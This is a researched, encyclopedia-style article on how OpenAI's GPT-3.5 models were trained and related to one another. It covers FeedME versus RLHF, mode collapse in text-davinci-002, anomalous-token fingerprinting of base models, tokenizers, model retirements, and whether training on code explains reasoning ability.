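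Most of janus's observations still hold after the correction. text-davinci-002 gave stereotyped answers, favoured certain numbers and returned to the same endings, and raising the temperature did not restore its variety. The correction also does not affect the observations about the two over-optimized models. In the update, janus drew the narrower conclusion that a training method other than RLHF can also produce mode collapse and attractors.

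Because text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised tuning rather than RLHF, the claim that RLHF had caused its mode collapse was wrong, as were arguments that relied on it. For example, janus had remarked in the footnote about code-davinci-002 that extra pretraining changed a model's favourite numbers far less than RLHF did. That remark actually compared extra pretraining with supervised tuning. The experiments could not show whether reinforcement learning would have narrowed the model's outputs more or less than supervised tuning did. Later tests, such as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), examined that question.

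## What OpenAI's model index disclosed, from November 2022

Within about two and a half weeks of janus's correction, OpenAI published a documentation page called "Model index for researchers", which listed its API models and how it had trained them. According to the page, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME and text-davinci-003, which it had just released, with PPO. The page also made the name GPT-3.5 public and identified code-davinci-002 as the base model of text-davinci-002.

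### Date and contents

The index appeared in late November or the first days of December 2022. On 19 November, the January footnote was still the only information from OpenAI about the method that janus knew of. Jérémy Scheurer then reported, in a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models, and he named text-davinci-003 as one of them. OpenAI had released that model only days before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November. By 6 December, AIwire (2022) had repeated OpenAI's definition of GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021.

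A participant in a later LessWrong dispute dated the index to October 2022. An earlier version without text-davinci-003 could have existed, but November is more likely, given Scheurer's comment and the fact that janus did not know of any such page.

OpenAI has since taken the page down, but a web archive holds a copy and several papers repeat parts of it. Ye, Chen and colleagues cited it in March 2023, in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, for how the models they compared were trained. In November 2023, *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, a study of summarization, repeated the entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both papers agree with Scheurer's summary on these two models, so OpenAI does not seem to have changed the training methods it listed for them during the first year. Early readers noticed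 that the index gave no training method for text-ada-001, the smallest of the instruction-following models.

The table combines the index's entries with what OpenAI had already disclosed about its first beta model. The last column compares each model's base model and training method with those of the models in the InstructGPT paper.

| API model | Base model | Training method | Nearest model in the InstructGPT paper |
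|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | davinci (GPT-3) | SFT on demonstrations | 175-billion-parameter SFT model |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci (GPT-3) | FeedME | same base, but no model with this method |
| text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 | smaller GPT-3 models | FeedME | no model with this method |
| text-ada-001 | smallest GPT-3 model | not given at first | unknown |
| code-davinci-002 | none, as it is itself a base model | pretraining on text and code | none |
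| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | none |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5, exact starting point not given | PPO | PPO models, but on a newer base |

No row in the index combines GPT-3 with PPO, as the paper's 175-billion-parameter PPO model did. Customers who wanted that model could instead use text-davinci-001, which had the same base model but was trained with a different method, or text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO on a different base model. OpenAI had not used PPO on any earlier instruction-following model whose training method it disclosed, including the default model of January 2022.

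The index also corrected the mistake about the base model, but this correction was easier to miss. Scheurer suggested systematically comparing davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to see how fine-tuning and RLHF each change a model's outputs. That plan still used davinci as the baseline, which should have been code-davinci-002.

Secondary accounts of which model was trained from which can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues say that the Codex model code-cushman-001 was made by training davinci on code. The published Codex models had at most 12 billion parameters, and further training does not shrink a model, so they cannot have come from davinci, which has 175 billion.

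### How FeedME works

FeedME stands for "feedback made easy". OpenAI never published a full account of it, but outlined the main steps in the index. Existing models answer a set of prompts, and labelers rate the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7. OpenAI keeps only the answers rated 7, adds human demonstrations, and fine-tunes a model on both, using the usual next-token loss for supervised fine-tuning.

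That last step uses no reward model, and the model being trained does not have to write any answers. Human labelers have already decided which samples go into the training data.

A little algebra shows what this selection does. Let p(y) be the probability that the sampling model gives answer y to some prompt, and a(y) the chance that a labeler gives that answer a 7. Among the answers that survive, y has the share

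q(y) = p(y) · a(y) / Σ_z p(z) · a(z).

The next-token loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. With enough samples, a model trained only on the surviving answers would therefore approach q.

As a made-up example, suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, and labelers give the first a 7 half the time and each of the others a 7 one time in ten.

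| Answer | Probability before, p | Chance of a 7, a | p × a | Probability after, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Labelers keep 26% of all samples, and answer A makes up 77% of those. Entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.12 bits (1.28 to 0.77 nats), so the model's answers have become much less varied without any reinforcement learning.

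Selection does not always lower entropy. If labelers gave every answer a 7 equally often, the surviving answers would have the same distribution as the originals. If they preferred D instead of A, with the same rates of 0.5 and 0.1, D would rise to 36%, A would fall to 29%, and entropy would rise slightly to 1.92 bits. Entropy fell in the earlier example because labelers preferred the answer that was already the most common.

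A single round of this selection is also too weak to explain the near-certainty that janus found in text-davinci-002. For answer A to go from 40% to 99%, labelers would have to give it a 7 about 150 times as often as the alternatives. Repeated rounds could have the same effect with much weaker preferences. If OpenAI sampled from the tuned model, had labelers give 7s at the same rates as before, and tuned again, A would reach 94% after the second round and 98.8% after the third. A could also start above 40% if the models that supplied the samples had already lost some of their variety.

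The formula leaves out the demonstrations and assumes that training fits the data well without overfitting. Selection can only change how often a model gives answers that the sampling models already produced, but demonstrations can introduce new ones. Demonstrations can also make a model's answers more uniform if labelers write in a common style. OpenAI did not disclose what share of the training data was demonstrations or how many times the model went through the data.

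Later researchers have used the name FeedME for a looser procedure. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on an alternative to RLHF, fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA-7B on the preferred answer from each of 49,516 pairs and called the result a FeedME model. This is looser because the preferred answer in a pair may still be poor, whereas OpenAI required model-written answers to be rated 7 out of 7.

Choosing the better of two answers is also a weaker form of selection than keeping only answers rated 7. If both answers come independently from the same model, choosing the better one can at most double an answer's share, even if that answer wins every comparison. Keeping only answers rated 7 has no such fixed limit. If labelers accept 5% of all samples, an answer that always gets a 7 becomes 20 times as common. Experiments with the FeedME model in *SuperHF* are therefore a poor guide to how much text-davinci-002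 changed.

### Where the rated samples came from

The index did not identify the models that wrote the highly rated answers. A commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* had asked Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, which models they were. Leike replied that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", probably with very few, if any, from base models.

This reply leaves open a role for reinforcement learning in text-davinci-002. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. They could have included PPO models, which OpenAI had by early 2022, models tuned only on demonstrations, or earlier FeedME models. If a PPO model among them kept giving the same answers, and labelers gave those answers a 7, then supervised tuning would have taught text-davinci-002 to repeat them as well. The commenter suggested that in this case it would make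 sense to attribute the behavior to RLHF, since fine-tuning would only have "cloned" it.

The four-answer example shows how large this indirect effect could be. Suppose half the samples come from the varied model, which gives answer A 40% of the time, and half from a PPO model that gives it 97% of the time. A then makes up 68.5% of the samples before anyone has rated them. If labelers have no preference, a model trained on the surviving answers will give A 68.5% of the time. If they give A a rating of 7 five times as often as the other answers, the model will give A 92% of the time.

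In the same thread, Scheurer agreed that the model's attractors could have come from the outputs of RLHF models. He thought RLHF was more likely than supervised fine-tuning to create such attractors in the first place, because the model trains on its own outputs. A reward that shifts the model towards one kind of answer also makes that kind of answer more common in the next batch of training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are fixed, so the model's outputs don't affect what it trains on next.

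This difference is smaller for a method that trains on the outputs of earlier models. If some of those were FeedME models, each generation would have produced some of the training data for the next. This feedback between released models would be slower than the feedback within a PPO run, and human labelers would check the answers each time. We do not know whether OpenAI did this, or how often.

Scheurer also noted that studying OpenAI's models could hardly settle the matter, because outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had trained them on or how it had generated that data. He proposed training several models with different methods on known data. Inspecting text-davinci-002 alone could not show which behaviors it had copied from PPO models and which arose during its own tuning.

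Leike's reply makes it possible that RLHF contributed indirectly to the model's mode collapse, but it does not restore the original claim that RLHF caused it. For an indirect effect to explain the greentext endings or the preference for 97, a PPO model with the same tendencies would have to have been among the models sampled for training data, and its answers would have to have been rated highly enough to be kept. No one outside OpenAI has shown that either happened.

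### Whether FeedME counts as RLHF

FeedME is not RLHF in the narrow sense that the InstructGPT paper uses, because the model being tuned does not generate answers and receive a reward for them. Some researchers use the term more broadly, for any method that improves a model's behavior through human ratings. One argued in a forum discussion that supervised training on demonstrations is not reinforcement learning, but that sampling answers, rating them and training the model to imitate the best ones is, especially if a developer repeats the cycle.

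The mathematics gives this view some support. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, changes a model's parameters in the direction

reward × gradient of log π(y | x),

averaged over answers y that the model itself has written to prompts x. Suppose that an answer earns a reward of 1 if it gets a 7, and 0 otherwise. The rejected answers then drop out of the average, and what remains is the ordinary supervised update on the accepted ones. For the first step, fine-tuning a model on its own top-rated answers and reinforcing it with this reward are the same operation, apart from a scaling factor.

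After that step, REINFORCE draws new answers from the changed model, while FeedME continues to train on the old ones. The two methods also differ from the start, because other models generated FeedME's samples and people wrote its demonstrations.

Critics of the wider usage held that reinforcement learning should have properties that FeedME lacks. One is that small differences in reward can eventually lead to large differences in behavior, as the model converges on whatever scores highest. FeedME treats all answers rated 7 alike. If many answers reliably get a 7, the model learns to produce a typical one, and further training does not push it toward the best one. But if better answers are consistently more likely to get a 7, repeated rounds of sampling and selection do converge on the best one, as they did on answer A in the example.

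In theory, PPO is much more sensitive than FeedME to small differences in labelers' preferences. One round of FeedME multiplied A's probability relative to B's by five because labelers gave A a 7 five times as often. With the InstructGPT paper's KL penalty, the optimum of the PPO objective has the same fivefold shift when A's reward is only 0.032 higher, a difference at which labelers would prefer A about 50.8% of the time. Actual runs stop short of that optimum.

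Another proposed criterion is credit assignment, which means working out which steps led to a good result. Suppose a program has once gone from state 2 to a large reward, and another time from state 1 through state 2 to a small one. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, can combine the two experiences and learn to go from state 1 through state 2 to the large reward. Simply imitating the best attempts would not find this route without further exploration.

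This criterion would also exclude REINFORCE, which nearly everyone accepts as reinforcement learning. It matters less for language models because their state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to exactly the same state and experiences cannot literally be joined. A model can still learn from one text what tends to work in a similar one, but supervised fine-tuning allows this generalization too.

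Teaching material is ambiguous in the same way. *Lecture 2* of RLHF Book's course on post-training covers rejection sampling, a method similar to FeedME that uses a reward model to select the answers for further fine-tuning. The course lists rejection sampling among the simpler tools for RLHF, but also calls instruction tuning followed by reward modeling and rejection sampling a step before "full RLHF".

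The choice of definition matters most for judging OpenAI's earlier statements, such as its August 2022 claim to rely mainly on RLHF for its deployed models. In *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, a LessWrong post under discussion in February 2025, the poster called the episode "a pretty definitive case of lying". Another participant disagreed that OpenAI had explicitly lied about text-davinci-002, but accepted that readers could easily mistake that model for the paper's InstructGPT model. This participant thought that individual researchers had helped clear up the confusion, but that OpenAI as an organization had done little.

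The poster replied that OpenAI had at the least been extremely misleading for ten months, and asked for one example of someone who had not made the mistake in that time. Goyal, Li and Durrett nearly fit that description, because they had said they did not know how OpenAI trained the model, but they did not identify the right method either.

It is easier to support the charge that OpenAI was misleading than the charge that it lied. After the January footnote, OpenAI waited until the end of the year to describe the method it had actually used. Showing that its August statement was a lie would require evidence that OpenAI meant RLHF in the narrow sense and knew that readers would draw the wrong conclusion, and no such evidence emerged in the dispute.

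### What OpenAI left out

The index listed the training method for most of the models but gave almost no information about the data. OpenAI did not disclose how many demonstrations and highly rated samples it used, which prompts they answered, or how the data for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 differed. It cautioned that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so models with the same training method might have been trained on different data. Comparing the two FeedME models therefore does not isolate the effect of the new base model.

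Ye and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to explain why text-davinci-001 did poorly at finding names in text and labeling parts of speech, but about as well as its successors at reading comprehension. They suspected that the difference depended on which kinds of task OpenAI had included in supervised fine-tuning, but noted that they could not check this from the documentation. Their diagram of the models' descent connects GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with a dashed line because OpenAI had not specified how the training of the two series differed.

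The largest gap in the index is which model OpenAI started from when it trained text-davinci-003. OpenAI called text-davinci-003 an improvement on text-davinci-002, which might mean that it trained text-davinci-002 further with PPO. OpenAI might equally have fine-tuned code-davinci-002 on demonstrations, as in the InstructGPT paper, and then applied PPO. The word "improvement" fits either case because it could describe the quality of the product.

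These possibilities matter when comparing the two models to measure the effect of PPO. If OpenAI continued from text-davinci-002's weights, the difference between the models shows what the additional training did, though that training may have included more than PPO. If it started again from code-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 may never have gone through FeedME, in which case the difference reflects both the absence of FeedME and the addition of PPO. Ye and colleagues treat text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with RLHF added, which is a natural reading of OpenAI's description, but OpenAI did not explicitly say this.

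OpenAI also did not rule out other changes between March and November 2022. Readers of the index wondered whether text-davinci-003 had different pretraining data, or whether OpenAI had briefly trained the base model further with a modified objective, a technique that Google researchers had recently reported to be very efficient. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either. The index entry, as *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* reproduces it, mentions only PPO with reward models trained on human comparisons. It omits the supervised stage that came before PPO in the InstructGPT paper, so it could have left out other changes too.

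### ChatGPT's place in the series

The same uncertainty extends to ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had fine-tuned from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, "which finished training in ...". Human trainers talked with the chatbot. OpenAI then picked model-written messages at random, sampled several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them. It trained reward models on these rankings, used those models to tune the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

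OpenAI's description does not support some users' conclusion that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were effectively the same model. They concluded this because the two came out within days of each other and both went through PPO. If "early 2022" refers to the particular model that OpenAI started from to make ChatGPT, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 fit, since both were on the API by 15 March. text-davinci-003 fits less well, because OpenAI released it in November. But the phrase could also refer to the series as a whole, in which case it does little to identify that model.

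In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI researcher Liam Fedus explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT and by a similar method, with conversational data added. But the name "InstructGPT" is ambiguous, because OpenAI sold both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models under it. The article describes InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5 released in January 2022, although the default model at that time was text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model. AIwire had called InstructGPT a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. Since OpenAI stated that ChatGPT came from GPT-3.5, Fedus was presumably referring to the base model that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shared.

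Ye and colleagues describe gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that OpenAI added to the API in March 2023, as an optimized version of text-davinci-003. They also suggest that it may have done worse on some tasks because it was smaller. Fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so both claims can be true only if OpenAI did more than fine-tune text-davinci-003. This account is therefore weak evidence about the origin of the first ChatGPT.

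Users who inspected the data that their browsers sent to ChatGPT found a field that gave the model's name as "text-davinci-002-render". Taken literally, the name would make ChatGPT a version of text-davinci-002 and so, according to the index, a FeedME model with no PPO. That contradicts OpenAI's description of how it trained ChatGPT. The name alone doesn't show whether OpenAI applied PPO on top of text-davinci-002 and kept part of the old name, or whether the label only identified a part of the web service.

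## Outside evidence about the base model, and what can still be checked

The claim that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 descend from code-davinci-002 rests mainly on OpenAI's model index. Outsiders never had the models' weights, but they could compare how the models reacted to unusual input, which vocabulary each used, how much text each accepted and how recent its knowledge was. The results agree with the index, although some of them also came from OpenAI.

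### A word the models could not repeat

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that certain tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When a user asked a model to repeat it, the model often produced an unrelated word.

A partial explanation is that GPT-3 inherited its tokens from GPT-2. Some odd strings were common enough in GPT-2's training text to get their own tokens, but may have been missing from GPT-3's more carefully selected text. A network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. If a token never appears in training, its embedding may stay close to its starting values.

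*Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, a February 2023 LessWrong post, used this to test whether models share an origin. If a model's reaction to such a token depends on those random values, two models trained from the same starting point should react alike, while unrelated models should react differently. Instruction tuning would probably not change the reaction, since the tuning data would rarely contain the token.

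The post's author first read samples of text, in which text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT responded much like code-davinci-002 and unlike davinci. Samples were not enough for the smaller models, because the base models' answers varied too much to show a pattern. The author therefore asked each tuned model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", sometimes supplying the first words of the reply, and noted a next token that the model strongly favored. The author then looked up the probability that each of five base models assigned to that token after the same prompt.

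In the results table, the third column gives the probability under the model that OpenAI's documents indicate is the base, and the last column gives the highest probability under any of the other four models.

| Tuned model and token | Tuned model | Its base model | Best of the other base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001, "Re" | 24.4% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001, "An" | 65.2% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
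| text-curie-001, "Go" | 11.9% | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta, "e" | 22.8% | davinci, 0.06% | babbage, 0.07% |
| text-davinci-001, "inc" | 67.2% | davinci, 0.003% | babbage, 0.02% |
| text-davinci-002, "dis" | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003, "dist" | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.06% |

"dis" is the start of "disperse", and "dist" is the start of "distribute". code-davinci-002 divided about 65% of its probability almost equally between them, and each of its two descendants favored one of them. davinci gave "dis" less than 1/800 of the probability that code-davinci-002 gave it. The match for text-curie-001 is similarly clear. A reader pointed out that the match for text-ada-001 is weak, because ada's figure is only about 1.5 times davinci's.

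The test failed on two models, text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta. OpenAI says both come from davinci, but davinci did not give their tokens high probability, so a missing match is poor evidence against descent. Strong matches look more trustworthy, since no unrelated base model in the table gave a tuned model's token more than about 0.2% probability. But seven cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the author already took code-davinci-002 to be the base of both later models. One commenter recommended measuring false matches and misses on models of known ancestry before relying on such tests. The post gives figures for only one anomalous token, though its author reported similar results with others.

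A match also cannot show which model came first, because all three GPT-3.5 models could descend from a fourth that OpenAI never released. The common ancestor would be expected to split evenly between the two words, as code-davinci-002 does, but a close relative of that ancestor might do the same.

The figures suggest an answer to a question the index left open: OpenAI may have trained text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002, not from text-davinci-002. Linares Pellicer's *GPT is something really wide* describes text-davinci-003 as the result of training text-davinci-002 further. But text-davinci-002 gave "dist" a probability of about 4 in a billion, and text-davinci-003 gave it 99.8%. PPO learns from the model's own samples, and text-davinci-002 would almost never have sampled "dist" here, even if this strange request had been in the training data. Training on other prompts would have had to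 reverse the preference as a side effect. Starting again from code-davinci-002 is a simpler explanation, because that model already gave each word a probability of about a third. However, this inference rests on one token, and an untrained embedding might respond erratically to any change in the network.

ChatGPT's reaction is weaker evidence of the same kind. In a tweet of 2 February 2023, preserved in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), the tester wrote that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably produced "distribute", while text-davinci-002 produced "disperse". This is slight evidence against taking the label "text-davinci-002-render" to mean that ChatGPT was derived from text-davinci-002. But with only two likely words, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 could easily have matched by chance.

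### Vocabulary, context length and training dates

A tokenizer splits a model's input text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's open-source tokenizer library, tiktoken, lists the vocabulary each API model uses. A copy in GeneNetwork's code repository assigns the r50k_base vocabulary to davinci and text-davinci-001, and p50k_base to code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

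| Model | Vocabulary | Training data up to |
|---|---|---|
| davinci, text-davinci-001 | r50k_base | October 2019 |
| code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | p50k_base | June 2021 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | cl100k_base | September 2021 |
| davinci-002 (a base model from 2023) | cl100k_base | September 2021 |

According to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*, r50k_base and p50k_base overlap substantially and usually give the same tokens for text other than code. This is consistent with how OpenAI made Codex's tokenizer, by adding tokens for runs of spaces to GPT-3's.

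A model needs an embedding for every token it reads. text-davinci-002 uses the p50k_base tokenizer, and davinci has no embeddings for the tokens that exist only in p50k_base, so ordinary instruction tuning of davinci could not have produced text-davinci-002. OpenAI would also have had to enlarge the vocabulary and train the new embeddings, and it had little reason to do that for a model meant to follow instructions in English.

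But separately trained models can share a vocabulary. code-davinci-001, code-cushman-001 and other early Codex models also use p50k_base, so the vocabulary is equally consistent with OpenAI having built text-davinci-002 on one of those. It rules out a simple descent from davinci, but it doesn't show that the base model was code-davinci-002.

Ye and colleagues describe gpt-3.5-turbo as an optimized version of text-davinci-003. A second reason to doubt this is that gpt-3.5-turbo uses a different vocabulary, cl100k_base, which would have required new embeddings.

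Like the index, tiktoken comes from OpenAI, but its list was easier to test because the API reported the token count for each request. In the forum thread *Tokenizers for davinci-002 and babbage-002*, a user sent short strings to two newer models and compared the counts with those from three candidate vocabularies. Anyone could have run the same test on text-davinci-002 while it was available, using indented code, which p50k_base should split into fewer tokens than r50k_base.

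The limits on input length are less informative. A 2023 version of OpenAI's model table, which Infosysta reproduced, lists 4,097 tokens for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 and 8,001 for code-davinci-002. *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023) gives the same figures. The difference is consistent with common descent, because a developer can train a model on long passages and then offer it with a lower limit. A higher limit for the text models would have been harder to explain, since a model usually needs extra training to handle longer passages.

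Both copies of the table give June 2021 as the end of the training data for all three models. For the older GPT-3 models, Linares Pellicer gives October 2019, which Kojima and colleagues had mistaken for the end of the fine-tuning data. Users had already seen part of this difference, since text-davinci-002 had information about the pandemic and text-davinci-001 did not. The three models would share a date if the two text models descended from code-davinci-002, but also if all three were trained separately on the same corpus.

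Together, the strong fingerprint matches are the best outside evidence that code-davinci-002 was the base, and the vocabulary and dates make davinci a very unlikely alternative. OpenAI's *Degraded performance on text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002* (2023) describes a February incident that affected both models, but this adds almost no evidence because they may simply have shared servers.

### A new model or more training for GPT-3?

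None of this shows whether OpenAI pretrained code-davinci-002 from random weights on text and code or continued training GPT-3 with more code.

OpenAI's closest thing to a statement about the base model is its March 2023 announcement of GPT-4, titled *GPT-4*. OpenAI wrote that it had rebuilt its whole deep learning system over the previous two years and had designed a supercomputer for it with Azure, Microsoft's cloud division. A year before the announcement, it had trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the system, and it fixed the bugs this exposed before training GPT-4.

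This favors a new pretraining run, because the natural way to test whether a system can train a large model from start to finish is to train one that way. The timing also fits if "a year ago" is approximate, because OpenAI released code-davinci-002 on 15 March 2022 and must have finished training it before then. However, OpenAI did not name code-davinci-002 in the announcement or say that GPT-3.5 had started from random weights. Continuing GPT-3's training on a large new corpus would also have tested much of the same system.

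The history of Codex supports the other reading. Chen and colleagues made the first Codex by training GPT models further on Python, and OpenAI released code-davinci-002 as the latest Codex model. *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* (Willison, March 2023) described Codex as "a GPT3 variant fine-tuned for code related tasks". But Willison was writing about the product as a whole, and a description that fits the 2021 models may not fit code-davinci-002.

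The vocabulary fits both possibilities. p50k_base largely overlaps with GPT-3's vocabulary, so OpenAI could have kept most of GPT-3's embeddings and added a few. It could also have reused a familiar tokenizer in a new training run so that it had less to debug.

The anomalous token " SolidGoldMagikarp" slightly favours the view that code-davinci-002 came from a new training run. If OpenAI had continued from davinci, the token's embedding might have changed little, and code-davinci-002 might have reacted to it as davinci did, but its reaction was quite different. However, text-davinci-001 also lost davinci's reaction, after presumably far less training, so the difference between the two base models is only weak evidence.

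A new run is the more likely of the two, mainly because of the "test run" statement. OpenAI has not published code-davinci-002's parameter count, number of training tokens or proportions of text and code.

If code-davinci-002 is GPT-3 with further training, its differences from davinci come from that training. If it is a new model, the differences could also come from its size, from better or more recent text, or from improvements in the training system, so training on code is only one possible cause.

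### The retirements

Researchers began to lose access to these models just as the differences between them had become clear. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI closed the Codex API, including code-davinci-002. According to Willison, customers had three days' notice. In its email to them, which a user posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI described Codex as a free limited beta and told them to move to gpt-3.5-turbo.

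After protests, OpenAI promised to keep the model available to researchers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* objected that applicants did not know who would qualify or how long they would wait, and that the access was for a limited, unspecified period. It added that a newer model was no substitute, because if a researcher repeats an experiment on a different model and gets a different result, the cause could be the change of model or a flaw in the original study.

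OpenAI kept code-davinci-002 running for a while after its official closure. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June, more than two months after that closure. This probably explains why *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, gives two shutdown dates for the model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024.

OpenAI also shut down davinci and all the text-davinci models on the second of those dates. Microsoft, which sold the same models through Azure, let existing customers keep using them for longer. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, deployments of code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 created before 6 July 2023 could run until 14 June 2024.

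OpenAI named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for the text-davinci models and davinci-002 as the replacement for davinci. It scheduled both replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and fine-tuned versions of davinci-002 for 23 October. In November 2026, OpenAI's table of upcoming shutdowns no longer included either model, which is consistent with the September shutdown having gone ahead. Microsoft's list of retired models gives 27 January 2025 as the retirement date for davinci-002, but its catalogue still described the model as generally available in October 2026.

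### davinci-002 is not text-davinci-002

Davinci's replacement, davinci-002, is a different model from text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, despite the similar names. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes a base model with no training to follow instructions, while text-davinci-002 is an instruction-tuned model from 2022 with a different vocabulary and older training data. The newer davinci-002 has the same vocabulary as gpt-3.5-turbo and training data up to September 2021, and Microsoft's *davinci-002* describes it as a smaller, faster model of the GPT-3 family.

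OpenAI announced davinci-002 in July 2023, so anyone who used the name before then must have meant another model. For example, a commenter on the February post about anomalous tokens wrote "davinci-002 and davinci-003" as shorthand for the two text-davinci models. In later papers, the name alone is ambiguous. It probably means text-davinci-002 if the paper describes a model that follows instructions, and the 2023 model if the paper uses it as an untuned baseline.

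### Which checks can be repeated

The vocabulary evidence is the easiest to check today. tiktoken is still in use, and *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) lists a release from August 2026. The documentation of *p50kbase*, a tokenizer package for the Go programming language, gives the public address of OpenAI's vocabulary file and a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone can download the file, recompute the checksum and see whether the file has changed since April 2023.

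Copies of OpenAI's old documentation are the only remaining evidence of the models' context lengths and training dates, because the public can no longer test them with long prompts or questions about recent events. Under OpenAI's current policy, some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, but there is no sign that OpenAI has offered this for the 2022 models.

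The fingerprint test has the same problem, because it needs token probabilities from the models. Researchers can still reanalyze the figures in the post and any outputs that people saved. They can also test the method on open models such as GPT-J, whose embeddings Rumbelow and Watkins used to find the strange tokens. They could tune copies of several open base models, then measure how often the method matches a copy to the right base model. The result would show how much confidence the 2023 matches deserve, even though code-davinci-002 is no longer available.

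## Did training on code give the models their reasoning ability?

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI published its model index, *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* (Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022) used OpenAI's descriptions of the models to trace each ability to a stage of training. The essay popularized the idea that GPT-3.5 models can reason in steps because OpenAI trained them on code. Later experiments support the weaker claim that code in the pretraining data improves some kinds of reasoning, usually modestly.

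### The argument and Denny Zhou's correction

The argument for code works by elimination. As Fu wrote in *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* (2022), a bilingual Chinese edition of the essay, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 differed from earlier models in two main ways, instruction tuning and training on code. davinci had neither, text-davinci-001 had only instruction tuning, and both were unable to do chain-of-thought reasoning. Instruction tuning was therefore probably not the reason, which left training on code as the main candidate.

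Denny Zhou, a co-author of the original chain-of-thought paper, corrected the claim that text-davinci-001 could not do chain-of-thought reasoning. It could, but it performed much worse than the later models. Fu amended the passage but kept the conclusion. Another sentence in the English essay still describes the model as unable to do it, while the Chinese version of that sentence describes the ability as weak.

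The correction weakens the argument because text-davinci-001 already had the ability in a weaker form. The later models may only have been better at something GPT-3 could already do, and any general improvement in the base model could explain that. If text-davinci-001 had lacked the ability altogether, something new in the later models would have to have supplied it.

Fu gave several other observations in support:

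- Google's PaLM had 5% code in its training data and could do chain-of-thought reasoning.
- The dataset for the first Codex was about 28% of the size of GPT-3's 570 GB of training data, and code-davinci-002 and its descendants could reason in this way.
- HELM, a large comparison of language models by researchers at Stanford, found strong language reasoning in models trained on code, including code-cushman-001, which has only 12 billion parameters.
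- With complex worked examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 had the best results of the time on the GSM8K word problems.

As an intuition for why code might help, the essay also notes that a procedural program solves a task step by step and an object-oriented program divides a complex task into simpler ones. Peter Liu of Google suggested that code may also help models learn long-range dependencies, because a closing bracket or a function call may depend on something far back, while the next word in a sentence usually depends on nearby words.

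These observations are weaker evidence than they appear. The 28% figure is the size of the code dataset relative to the text dataset, so code would have made up 22% of the total if OpenAI had simply combined them. The figure also describes the Codex data of 2021, and OpenAI never disclosed the mix for code-davinci-002. The results for PaLM and GSM8K show that models trained on code can reason well, but not that they would reason badly without it. PaLM is also three times the size of GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought reasoning emerges in sufficiently large models.

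The HELM result is harder to explain by scale because code-cushman-001 is small. But HELM compared existing models, and Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* that such models differ in size and amount of data, and that their developers often do not disclose how they trained them.

Fu acknowledged that all of this was correlation and that there was "no hard evidence" that code was the cause. Ma and colleagues were less careful in their introduction, where they cited Fu's essay among work that had "verified" the strong reasoning of models trained on code, although they wrote later in the paper that the exact effect of code was difficult to determine.

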